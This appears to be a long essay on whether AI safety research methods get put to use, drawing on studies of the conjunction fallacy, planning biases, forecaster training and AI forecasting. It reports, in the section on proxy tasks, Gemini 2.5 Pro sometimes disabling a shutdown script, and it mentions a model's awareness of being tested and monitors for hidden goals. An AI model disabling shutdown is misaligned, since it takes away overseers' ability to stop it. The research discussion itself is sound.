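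Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *if* its cause happens, and that this higher number then pulls up their estimate of both happening. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a new law requiring AI companies to monitor for misuse. With the law, a company has a 60% chance of adopting the probe, and without it 5%. Then:

- law and adoption: 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%
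- adoption with or without the law: 6% + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%

A funder who reads a convincing story about the law may answer with something closer to 60%.

*Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group in Istanbul saw only one of the statements, so the first group had no contrast to suggest that "suspension" meant suspension without an invasion. A reader of the essay offered a better defence of the groups' answers than that reading. The invasion may have been a plausible cause that the first group had not thought of. If so, the second group had good reason to give a higher number, and the first group's failure was one of imagination.

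The experiment can't settle this, because it shows that the two averages are inconsistent but not which was further from the truth. A deployment story might raise a funder's estimate because it contains a route the funder had overlooked, or only because it is coherent. If the funder had overlooked the route, their estimate of use by *any* route should rise too.

### Imagining success

Even a story with no new information can raise confidence. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that they then became more confident it was true. Koehler proposes that to do this, people temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it fits the evidence. On this account, any task that requires the assumption is enough to raise confidence, including writing a deployment story,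 because the writer has to suppose that somebody uses the result.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe the same pattern for hypothetical future events, and Tešić and Hahn also call it a consistent finding. Both papers cite Koehler, so these are not three independent confirmations. The added confidence isn't necessarily a mistake, because it would bring someone who began with too low an estimate closer to the truth. But it works against a method meant to correct optimism.

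Feeling certain is also a poor check on the result. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite studies in which answers that people called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time, even though people were willing to bet money on them.

Writing things down may also make it harder to tell good cases from bad ones. In an experiment on analogies, people judged how well pairs of stories matched. Those who wrote down their reasons rated the matches as sounder than a control group did, and were worse at telling real analogies from superficial similarities. People who only wrote down what they remembered of the stories also gave higher ratings, so giving reasons can't be the whole cause. A funder who must explain in writing why a new probe resembles Google's might likewise overrate the resemblance.

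### Asking for counts

Small changes in wording greatly affected how often people made one version of the conjunction error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students at the University of British Columbia to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one.

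| Change to the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| First estimate the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Ask how many of 100 men | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

A funder could copy this by asking how many of 100 methods that had reached the same stage as the probe would work on a frontier model, and then how many of the 100 would both work and be adopted. Someone who has just answered the first question would find it hard to give a larger number for the second.

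The new wording removed a contradiction, but the estimates could still be wrong. A student could answer 10 and 5 when the true figures were 40 and 30. Asking for counts also reduced the error in several other problems of the same type, but imagining 100 similar methods is harder when few exist. Tversky and Kahneman write that breaking a judgment into parts gives only "some protection" because people still judge each part by intuition.

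### Which parts of a story should help

These experiments suggest that a story, even an unlikely one, should be most useful where it includes things outside the researcher's control, such as the number of analysts or the release date of the next model. Including a limit on false alarms should also help, because a later test can show that the probe exceeds it. Stating what result would end the project should help too, if the team decides this before seeing the data.

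Details that make a story more convincing deserve suspicion because they can also make it less probable. For example, a new law, a recent attack in the news and a worried chief executive would each give the company a motive to install the probe, but a story that requires all three is less probable than one that requires only one of them. Leaving out steps can also make a story more convincing. According to Tešić and Hahn, people are more likely to believe simple explanations, so a route described in three steps may be more persuasive than the same route described in seven, even though all seven still have to happen.

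Stories also make success seem too likely relative to failure. Like the building in Kahneman and Tversky's example, a project can go wrong in many ways that are each unlikely, so no single account of failure seems probable. A funder could ask for several short accounts of how the probe ends up unused, and then estimate the overall chance of failure.

Tversky and Kahneman still see uses for scenarios, such as stimulating the imagination, showing that something is feasible, or setting limits on a probability. It would be sensible to use the story to find out what needs to be estimated, and to take the numbers from past cases where any exist. The forecast should be scored on whether anyone used the probe, not on whether the story came true, because a detailed story will almost certainly get something wrong. If the company installs the probe in September with 30 analysts, the research has been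 applied even though the story gave different details.

### What researchers and companies write now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends using theories of change and proxy tasks together. For a focused project, researchers start with how the work could help make advanced AI go well. They then choose a problem that has to be solved along the way, which the team calls a North Star, and find a proxy task for it that they can run on today's models. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the North Star. For example, a lie detector that detects only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get an excellent score but miss every lie the model planned more carefully.

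The team distinguishes work on proxy tasks from applied work, such as monitoring for misuse today, where the task is itself the goal, so success on a proxy task does not count as application.

The team identified some obstacles by thinking through theories of change. It is enthusiastic about using a model's internals to influence how the model learns, but warns that a company would adopt such a method only if the benefit were large, because standard training software would need significant changes. The method would also have to work better than the obvious alternative, getting better training data. This gives the first premise some support from people who know how a large AI company trains its models.

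A supporter commenting on the team's announcement went further and claimed, without giving data, that many fields had proved that methods which solve proxy tasks are more likely to be applied. The stroke treatments described earlier are a counterexample, since those that went on to human trials had done about as well in animals as those that did not. Success on a proxy task presumably predicts application better when the task closely resembles the real use.

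Many published theories of change are too short to use for forecasting. The entry *Pragmatic interpretability* in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) covers an area with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Its theory of change is a one-sentence prediction that researchers can "rapidly develop" monitoring and control tools with "immediate, measurable impact" on problems such as hidden goals. It doesn't specify a user, decision or date. One sentence about a whole research area can hardly do so, but a funder would still need a separate story for each project.

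Even short theories can be useful to critics. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes through a list of them and rejects several, including the ideas that interpretability would help people predict future systems or audit models for deception. The objection about auditing looks weaker now that Anthropic has used steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although that audit mainly exposed the model's awareness of being tested.

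Safety cases are closer to real decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Under arrangements it published in November, each move from research to internal use to release requires a review of the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

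A deployment story is a prediction about what will happen to one piece of research. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, but a researcher can use a gap in one to identify who would use a result and what decision it would inform. For example, if reviewers will not approve a model without better evidence about long prompts, a probe that handles long prompts has an obvious use. Outside researchers can't look for these gaps if a company keeps its safety cases private.

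### Discoveries without a theory of change

The best-known objection to DeepMind's advice came from a researcher commenting on the announcement. The deliberately provocative version is that nobody can identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years, they might never have started. The commenter wanted more curiosity-driven work aimed at understanding intelligence itself.

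DeepMind's team had anticipated the objection and thought it "might be true". Its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field needs, but agreed that some people should do it. They argued that there is probably too much of it already because researchers enjoy it, so the next researcher to choose a direction should lean toward practical work.

One commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental approaches. Another said that curiosity had also driven most progress in AI, and so had helped create the dangers that safety researchers now worry about. The original critic answered that deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, rose when the field set aside understanding in favour of measurable results, but admitted that this explanation was easy to construct in hindsight.

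Neither side counted cases. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and we don't have a list of equally curious people whose work led nowhere. The claim about incremental progress is also hard to test, because whether it holds depends on how far back one traces an invention, as the American studies of weapons and innovations found.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives more recent cases. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to better versions of a different kind of model. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to and almost immediately used it themselves to find a record-setting classifier, so this case gives less support to the argument for undirected work. Both results made AI systems more capable, which is different from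 making them safer.

The objection is strongest against funders who refuse anything without a deployment story. A 1% chance of a discovery as valuable as 200 probes is a better bet than a 50% chance of one probe. But this is an argument about what to fund, and the 1% may still be a good estimate of applicability. If nobody can say who would use a result, its use is probably distant or hard to predict, but the result is not necessarily worthless.

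DeepMind's compromise for exploratory projects is a time limit. Researchers follow their curiosity for a set period, often about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that their findings help with. If they find none, the team advises extending the project at most once. The team accepts that some areas need longer, but the limit at least makes researchers decide whether to continue.

### When a metric replaces understanding

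In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh criticizes what happens after researchers adopt proxy tasks. Yogesh argues that interpretability has two separate standards of success, which are whether researchers learned something true about how a model works and whether a method improved a chosen result, such as the share of attacks detected. Methods that examine a model's internals take extra effort, but they have to compete by the second standard with simpler methods that don't. The work that continues is whatever improved the result most, and researchers no longer ask separately whether anyone understood the model.

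The main example is a method that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation produced a description, and that the description may include things the activation does not contain. A monitor based on the method might report that a model was thinking about being tested when it was not. This weakness is real, but one example can't show that proxy tasks are driving out research on understanding. Showing that would require some record of what researchers dropped and why.

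Google DeepMind's team anticipates this objection and argues that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can hide a goal in a model and see whether colleagues find it, or use their explanation of a behaviour to predict what a change will do. The team took the second approach when Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The team explained the behaviour and tested the explanation in a single experiment, without using the model's internals.

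Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which carried out the steering on Sonnet 4.5, instead explores freely until it thinks it knows what is going on, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. DeepMind considers the team unusually successful but doubts that most researchers could work this way.

How well a method must be understood also depends on who uses it. A misuse team can rely on a probe that nobody fully understands, as long as it keeps testing the probe against fresh examples of known attacks. An auditor checking whether a model has a hidden goal has no correct answers to test against, so has much more reason to want to know why the method works.

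## Which practices have been shown to improve these estimates

A practice can change people's estimates without improving them, and "improving" can mean two things. It can mean less average bias, so that forecast dates are no longer too early on the whole. It can also mean better discrimination, so that the agendas that reach use first are the ones with the earliest forecast dates. A crude correction can fix the bias and leave discrimination as bad as it was:

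| | Forecast | Forecast plus a year | Actual time to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 12 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| Agenda B | 18 months | 30 months | 24 months |

The original forecasts were too early by 18 and 6 months, an average of 12. Adding a year to both brings the average error to zero and cuts the typical error from 12 months to six, which would help a company plan its staffing. But the order of the forecasts stays the same, so a funder looking for the agenda that companies will use first would still wrongly pick A.

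Many trials of these practices measure only whether predictions change. Those that also record outcomes mostly report average bias, and few report discrimination.

### Listing the steps

In 2004 Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. According to *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014), people who first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates. *Bigger Not Better* (Peetz, Buehler and colleagues, 2015) reports that Kruger and Evans consistently found less bias after people listed the parts of a task, but usually no better discrimination.

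Every prediction in the 2004 studies was too optimistic to begin with, so they couldn't show whether listing corrects errors or just makes all estimates bigger. Peetz and colleagues tested this with spending, which people underestimate for a whole week but predict fairly well for a single event. Half of the participants listed their expected expenses before predicting the total, and the rest listed them afterwards. These are the average amounts, with the correlation between predicted and actual spending as the measure of discrimination:

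| Spending on | Predicted and actual, no list first | Predicted and actual, list first | Correlation, without and with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 83 and 131 | 170 and 173 | 0.77 and 0.58 |
| A weekend | 60 and 73 | 117 and 79 | 0.80 and 0.19 |
| A vacation | 416 and 489 | 624 and 517 | 0.72 and 0.76 |
| A week (later study) | 112 and 150 | 179 and 180 | 0.41 and 0.71 |
| An event | 48 and 51 | 105 and 80 | 0.94 and 0.72 |

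Listing removed the bias for weeks but created the opposite bias for weekends, vacations and events. The correlation fell in three comparisons and rose in two. In the first study, people bought only about half of the things on their lists. The samples were small (64 people in the first study, after nearly half had dropped out), so the individual correlations are unreliable, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

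Estimates also depend on which steps people list. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a document. Students gave shorter estimates when the question mentioned adding italics and boldface than when it mentioned no steps. Mentioning the fiddly special characters raised the average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Similarly, a funder might expect a misuse probe to be in use sooner if they read that engineers must "set a threshold and switch it on" than if they read that engineers must "get approval from the security team", though both steps are necessary.

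In *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, Carney and Ülkümen showed 1,150 people the same recipe information in either 5 or 15 steps. The 15-step version raised estimates of the cooking time only among people who had first read an article presenting cooking as a game of chance. The number of steps made no clear difference among those who had read that it was a game of skill. Engineers who see adoption as a matter of competence may therefore list 15 steps without changing their estimate of when it will happen. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, found no reduction in the planning fallacy when online workers broke down a to-do list.

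The most relevant result for research that is years from use is in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* (Moher, 2012). Across five studies, listing a task's steps lengthened estimates less when the task was in the distant future. Moher attributes this to people thinking more abstractly about the steps of a distant task. The 78-laboratory study casts doubt on that explanation, but the result could still hold, for instance because people can't name many steps of a distant task. If it does, listing steps will have the least effect on forecasts for 2030, which have the most room for error.

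### Planning backward from the goal

Project managers often recommend planning backward from the finished project to the present. Wiese and colleagues ran the first experiments on this, randomly assigning people to plan backward, forward or in whatever order they liked. The table shows how long before the deadline people expected to finish.

| Task | Planned backward | Planned forward | No instruction |
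|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imaginary date | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| An imaginary school assignment | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Students' own projects | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Online workers' own projects | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners made less optimistic estimates in all four experiments. Only the fourth, with 187 online workers, recorded when people finished. Among the 125 who reported finishing within two weeks, backward planners finished an average of 0.2 days later than they had predicted, compared with 1.9 days for forward planners and 1.2 days for those given no instructions.

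Wiese and colleagues attribute the improvement to more cautious predictions. But among people who finished, backward planners predicted finishing about 0.7 days later than everyone else and actually finished about 0.75 days earlier. About half of the improvement may therefore have come from people finishing sooner, though the split is uncertain because neither difference is statistically significant by itself. Finishing sooner helps people who are planning their own projects, but a funder's backward planning can't make a company install a probe faster.

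The fourth experiment offers weak evidence that backward planning improves discrimination. Across all groups, people who predicted finishing a day earlier finished only about 0.3 days earlier on average, whereas perfect discrimination without exaggeration would give a full day. The relationship looked stronger among backward planners, but the difference fell just short of significance. The analysis also leaves out 36 people who replied but hadn't finished, whose forecasts were presumably some of the worst.

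### Obstacles, observers and imagined failure

Asking people directly about obstacles has had mixed results. Wiese and colleagues suggest that people who want to finish soon find reasons to dismiss the obstacles they have just named. They also cite a study in which people imagined scenarios that differed from their original plan but did not change their predictions. A researcher who wants a grant has at least as much reason to dismiss obstacles as a student who wants to finish an assignment early.

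In four studies reported in *Perspectives on prediction* (Buehler, Griffin and colleagues, 2012), people imagined an upcoming task either through their own eyes or as an onlooker would see it. Those who took the onlooker's perspective predicted later completion times, and their predictions were less biased. They paid more attention to possible obstacles and less to their plans, and their wish to finish had less influence on the date they predicted. It is unclear whether the method helps anyone tell quick tasks from slow ones, and the real observers in the 1994 tutorial experiment were no more accurate than the students.

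The premortem, a popular exercise in business, asks a team to suppose that its project has already failed and to write down why. For the misuse probe, the team might write that false alarms overwhelmed the analysts, or that the company changed its model before anyone had retrained the probe. The exercise makes it acceptable to voice doubts, and it should help counter people's tendency to think success is likely because they have imagined it. But listing reasons for failure or becoming less confident doesn't necessarily make a team's forecast more accurate, and a team that was already too pessimistic would become more so. Nobody seems to have compared forecasts made after a premortem with what later happened.

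The closest evidence comes from the thesis students' worst-case dates, which were less biased than their best guesses but no more accurate. A premortem might do better because it asks for specific causes, and a team can act on some of them before they do harm. That would be a good reason to hold one even if the forecast didn't improve.

### Using past cases

Wiese and colleagues cite two publications that Flyvbjerg wrote or co-wrote as evidence that reference class forecasting has reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction projects. This is encouraging, although Flyvbjerg is the method's main advocate. We would also expect any method that raises the initial estimate to reduce overruns. If planners add 40% to the predicted cost of every railway, the average overrun will shrink, but the planners will be no better at predicting which railways will go over budget.

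Reference classes can help distinguish projects that are more likely to be applied from those that are less likely, if different kinds of project have different base rates. Suppose companies went on to use 20% of past methods for monitoring models and 3% of past methods for explaining whole networks. Those base rates would help a funder a lot in comparing one proposal of each kind, but not in comparing two monitoring proposals.

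Randomised tests now exist for predictions about personal projects. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) first ran two studies with 322 people, who reported that they usually finished slightly later than predicted. Knowing this did not make their next prediction less optimistic. In four more studies, with 1,425 people, some participants had to recall when they finished similar past projects and use those times in the new prediction. This reduced optimistic bias in three of the four studies.

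As part of the method, Friesdorf asked people to recall how much later they had finished than they originally expected, because finishing a day before the deadline sounds like a success even if the plan was to finish a week before it. A laboratory would therefore need to record both when its researchers predicted their methods would go into use and when they actually did.

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, suggest that people judging an AI project neglect the success rate of similar projects. They cite experiments in which people used probabilities better when they were shown graphs or could draw samples from a distribution, and they propose applying such tools to AI safety. The proposal is reasonable, but their article is a review and includes no trial with safety researchers.

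### Training forecasters

The best evidence that a practice can improve discrimination comes from geopolitical forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training.

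*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. In the first year, some volunteers got about 45 minutes of probability training, which taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others spent the same time on scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid incoherent stories. The rest got no training. Each combination of training and teamwork had about 177 people.

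Forecasters given probability training were more accurate than those given scenario training, who were more accurate than those given no training. Probability training improved both calibration and discrimination. The gains were modest. Among volunteers working alone, forecasts from the middle of the period a question was open had a Brier score of 0.18 after probability training and 0.20 after either scenario training or none. These scores are half the published figures, which use a scale from 0 to 2.

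Of the methods in these trials, scenario training is the most similar to writing a deployment story. Its results weakly support writing such stories and more strongly support combining them with base rates. But the comparison is loose, because scenario training also taught people to question their assumptions and consider the worst case, which a deployment story may not do.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training for all four years. The training never took more than an hour, and it lowered Brier scores by 6% to 11% each year. Its content changed, and by the third year it also covered political reasoning, so the four results are not exact repetitions of one trial. The gains are also small enough that a laboratory that trained 20 grant reviewers probably wouldn't notice them.

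The trials also have limits that matter for safety research. Trained and untrained volunteers could all see their scores as questions closed, so the trials measured the benefit of training only for people already getting feedback, not for someone who waits five years for a result. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, points out that they mostly concerned events less than a year away, so the results are not direct evidence about longer forecasts.

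Kokotajlo also describes an attempt to find out which part of the training worked. Forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. This supports the outside view, but the forecasters chose when to apply it, and may have done so on questions that had good comparisons and were easier to predict.

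Choosing forecasters by their record had a larger effect than training. In its second year, the project put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into elite teams. In the first week of a question, their Brier score was about half that of untrained volunteers working alone (0.125 against 0.23). Working together explains some of the difference, but performance was also fairly stable between years, with a correlation of 0.65. A funder could choose reviewers this way if it had enough scored forecasts to tell skill from luck.

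### Judging forecasters by their explanations

Without track records, a funder might pick the reviewers who write the most convincing explanations. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, examined over 55,000 forecasts with written reasons from the same tournament. People's ratings of the explanations correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, but length was essentially unrelated to forecast accuracy. A three-page deployment story may therefore impress a grant committee more than a half-page one without being any more reliable.

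The team also had a language model score each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. A combination of these scores correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. The combined score was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. In a second, independent set of forecasts, the correlations were slightly lower, at 0.16 and 0.46. On this evidence, a funder could reasonably use such a score to decide whose estimates to discount, but not to decide which of two proposals will be put to use.

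### What each practice has achieved

| Practice | Changes estimates | Reduces average bias | Improves discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing steps | Often, less for distant tasks | Only where estimates were too low | Usually not |
| Planning backward | Yes, in four experiments | Yes, in the one that checked | Weak hint |
| Naming obstacles | Mixed results | Not established | Not established |
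| Observer's perspective | Yes, in four studies | Yes | Unknown |
| Past cases, construction | Yes | Yes, by its advocates' evidence | Unknown |
| Past cases, personal projects | Usually | In three of four studies | Unknown |
| Premortem | Plausible | Unknown | Unknown |
| Probability training | Yes | Better calibration | Yes, for short-range political questions |

The practices with the best results depend on past records and quick feedback, both of which safety research mostly lacks. Reference class forecasting needs a list of past methods and their outcomes. Probability training also teaches people to look for reference classes, and its trials took place where feedback arrived within months. Planning backward and taking an observer's perspective need neither records nor quick feedback, but the evidence for them comes from tasks that people planned to do themselves, usually within weeks.

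Safety research could have both base rates and feedback. Following up the 2023 annual review, as suggested earlier, would supply a first set of base rates. For quicker feedback, a funder could ask about steps toward use, with questions that can be answered within months, such as "Will this probe beat the company's text classifier on long prompts by June?" Someone who is good at predicting test results may be bad at predicting what companies adopt, so the funder would still need to ask some questions about adoption and wait longer for the answers.

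AI research already produces fast feedback about test results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) introduces a set of 11,488 pairs of research ideas, each with a record of which idea scored higher on a benchmark. Researchers could use these pairs to train people as well as models. However, the records don't show whether people ended up using the winning ideas, and the history of stroke treatments is a reason not to assume that they did.

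Another substitute is predicting what other researchers will do next, but success at this is hard to interpret. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave language models the literature on 52 topics up to a cutoff and compared their ideas with later papers. One family of models beat a stronger competitor while making broader forecasts, and the team could not tell how much the breadth had helped. A broad forecast such as "Companies will use activations to monitor models" would also score well, but it would not help a funder choose which project to support.

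### AI systems as outside forecasters

An AI forecaster isn't competing for grants and can assess a thousand proposals in an afternoon. On ordinary questions about events, the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The choice of bot still matters, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. The top four individual forecasters were all people.

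The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another set of questions. The comparison uses statistically adjusted human forecasts from 2024, so the exact ranking is less certain than the overall result.

Unlike most of these questions, applicability estimates are usually conditional, because a funder wants to know what will happen if it pays for the work. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since then, but nobody has published a good measure of how much.

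Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If a donor funds a project, we never learn what would have happened without the money. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this problem in a simulated world by copying a saved game, changing one thing and playing on, so that both versions have a known outcome. Success in a game would show that a system understands the question, but not that it understands how AI companies choose their safeguards.

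Forecasters of both kinds have been poor at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics) that year. A forecaster who underestimates how fast models improve might overestimate how long a method will take to develop, but might also fail to foresee that a new kind of model will make the method obsolete, so the net error could go either way.

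*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) directly tested whether models could tell which of two AI research ideas would work better. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with help finding relevant papers. Those models are now old, and the researchers went on to train a specialised system, so the result is a poor guide to what AI can do today. But the same models could discuss research ideas fluently, which is a good reason to test separately whether a model can tell better ideas from worse ones.

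To test how well AI systems make these estimates, reviewers could record the systems' estimates about current agendas alongside their own. Agendas from 2021 would be a poor test because the training data of a system trained in 2026 covers ChatGPT and the Claude audits, so the system would be recalling outcomes rather than forecasting them.

### An experiment that would settle more

None of these trials measured whether a safety method reached use. A suitable experiment would randomly assign reviewers with some knowledge of AI safety to one of four groups:

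- The control group reads a summary of each agenda and rewrites it in plain words.
- The story group writes a short deployment story for each agenda.
- The base rate group sees how often companies went on to use similar past methods.
- The last group sees the base rates and then writes the stories.

All reviewers then estimate the probability that each agenda will be in use within 12 months and within 24 months. The control group also writes something, because writing alone might affect judgment. The groups should also have the same amount of time.

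The organisers would define use before collecting any forecasts. For example, they might require the name of the model and, as evidence, either a public document or a confidential statement from the company. Use by any route would count, whether or not anyone had described that route beforehand. People who haven't seen the forecasts would check the outcomes at 12 and 24 months. The forecasts would stay sealed until then because experts' opinions of a method might affect a company's interest in it.

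On the first day, the organisers could see whether stories or base rates changed the estimates. They could measure bias and discrimination only once they knew which agendas had reached use. To measure discrimination, they could compare the average probability a reviewer gave to agendas that reached use with the average for those that didn't. A uniform bias, such as ten percentage points added to every estimate, wouldn't change that difference.

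To find an effect of $d = 0.3$ on reviewers' scores, with an 80% chance of detecting it and the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.3^2} \approx 175$$

reviewers, or 700 in all. This may be more than the field can supply. The recent surveys of safety researchers described earlier reached 93 and about 125 people. If the effects of stories and base rates simply add up, the organisers can compare everyone who wrote stories with everyone who didn't, and manage with half as many. Otherwise they would have to recruit from neighbouring fields, and the result would be partly about people who know less than real grant reviewers do.

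Even 700 reviewers can be too few in another sense if they all judge the same agendas. Suppose stories make reviewers more hopeful about probes and less hopeful about sparse autoencoders. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on what happens to those few agendas, and asking more people about them does not produce any more outcomes. If $J$ is the number of agendas and $\tau$ is how much the benefit of the practice varies from one agenda to another, the variance of the measured difference between two groups is roughly

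$$\frac{2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{J}$$

with both parts in units of the spread between reviewers' scores. Take $\tau = 0.5$, an invented but plausible value. With 20 agendas, 175 reviewers per group provide only as much information as 84 would if the benefit were the same for every agenda, and the smallest effect the experiment could reliably find rises from 0.3 to 0.43. No number of extra reviewers would bring it below 0.31. With 100 agendas, the 175 reviewers are worth 144.

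A long list is even more important when successes are rare. If 5% of agendas reach use within 24 months, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 will, and then the experiment could not measure discrimination. With 200 agendas, about ten would be expected to succeed. No reviewer could write 200 careful stories, but each could take a random 20. The annual reviews of safety research already list several hundred papers and posts to choose from.
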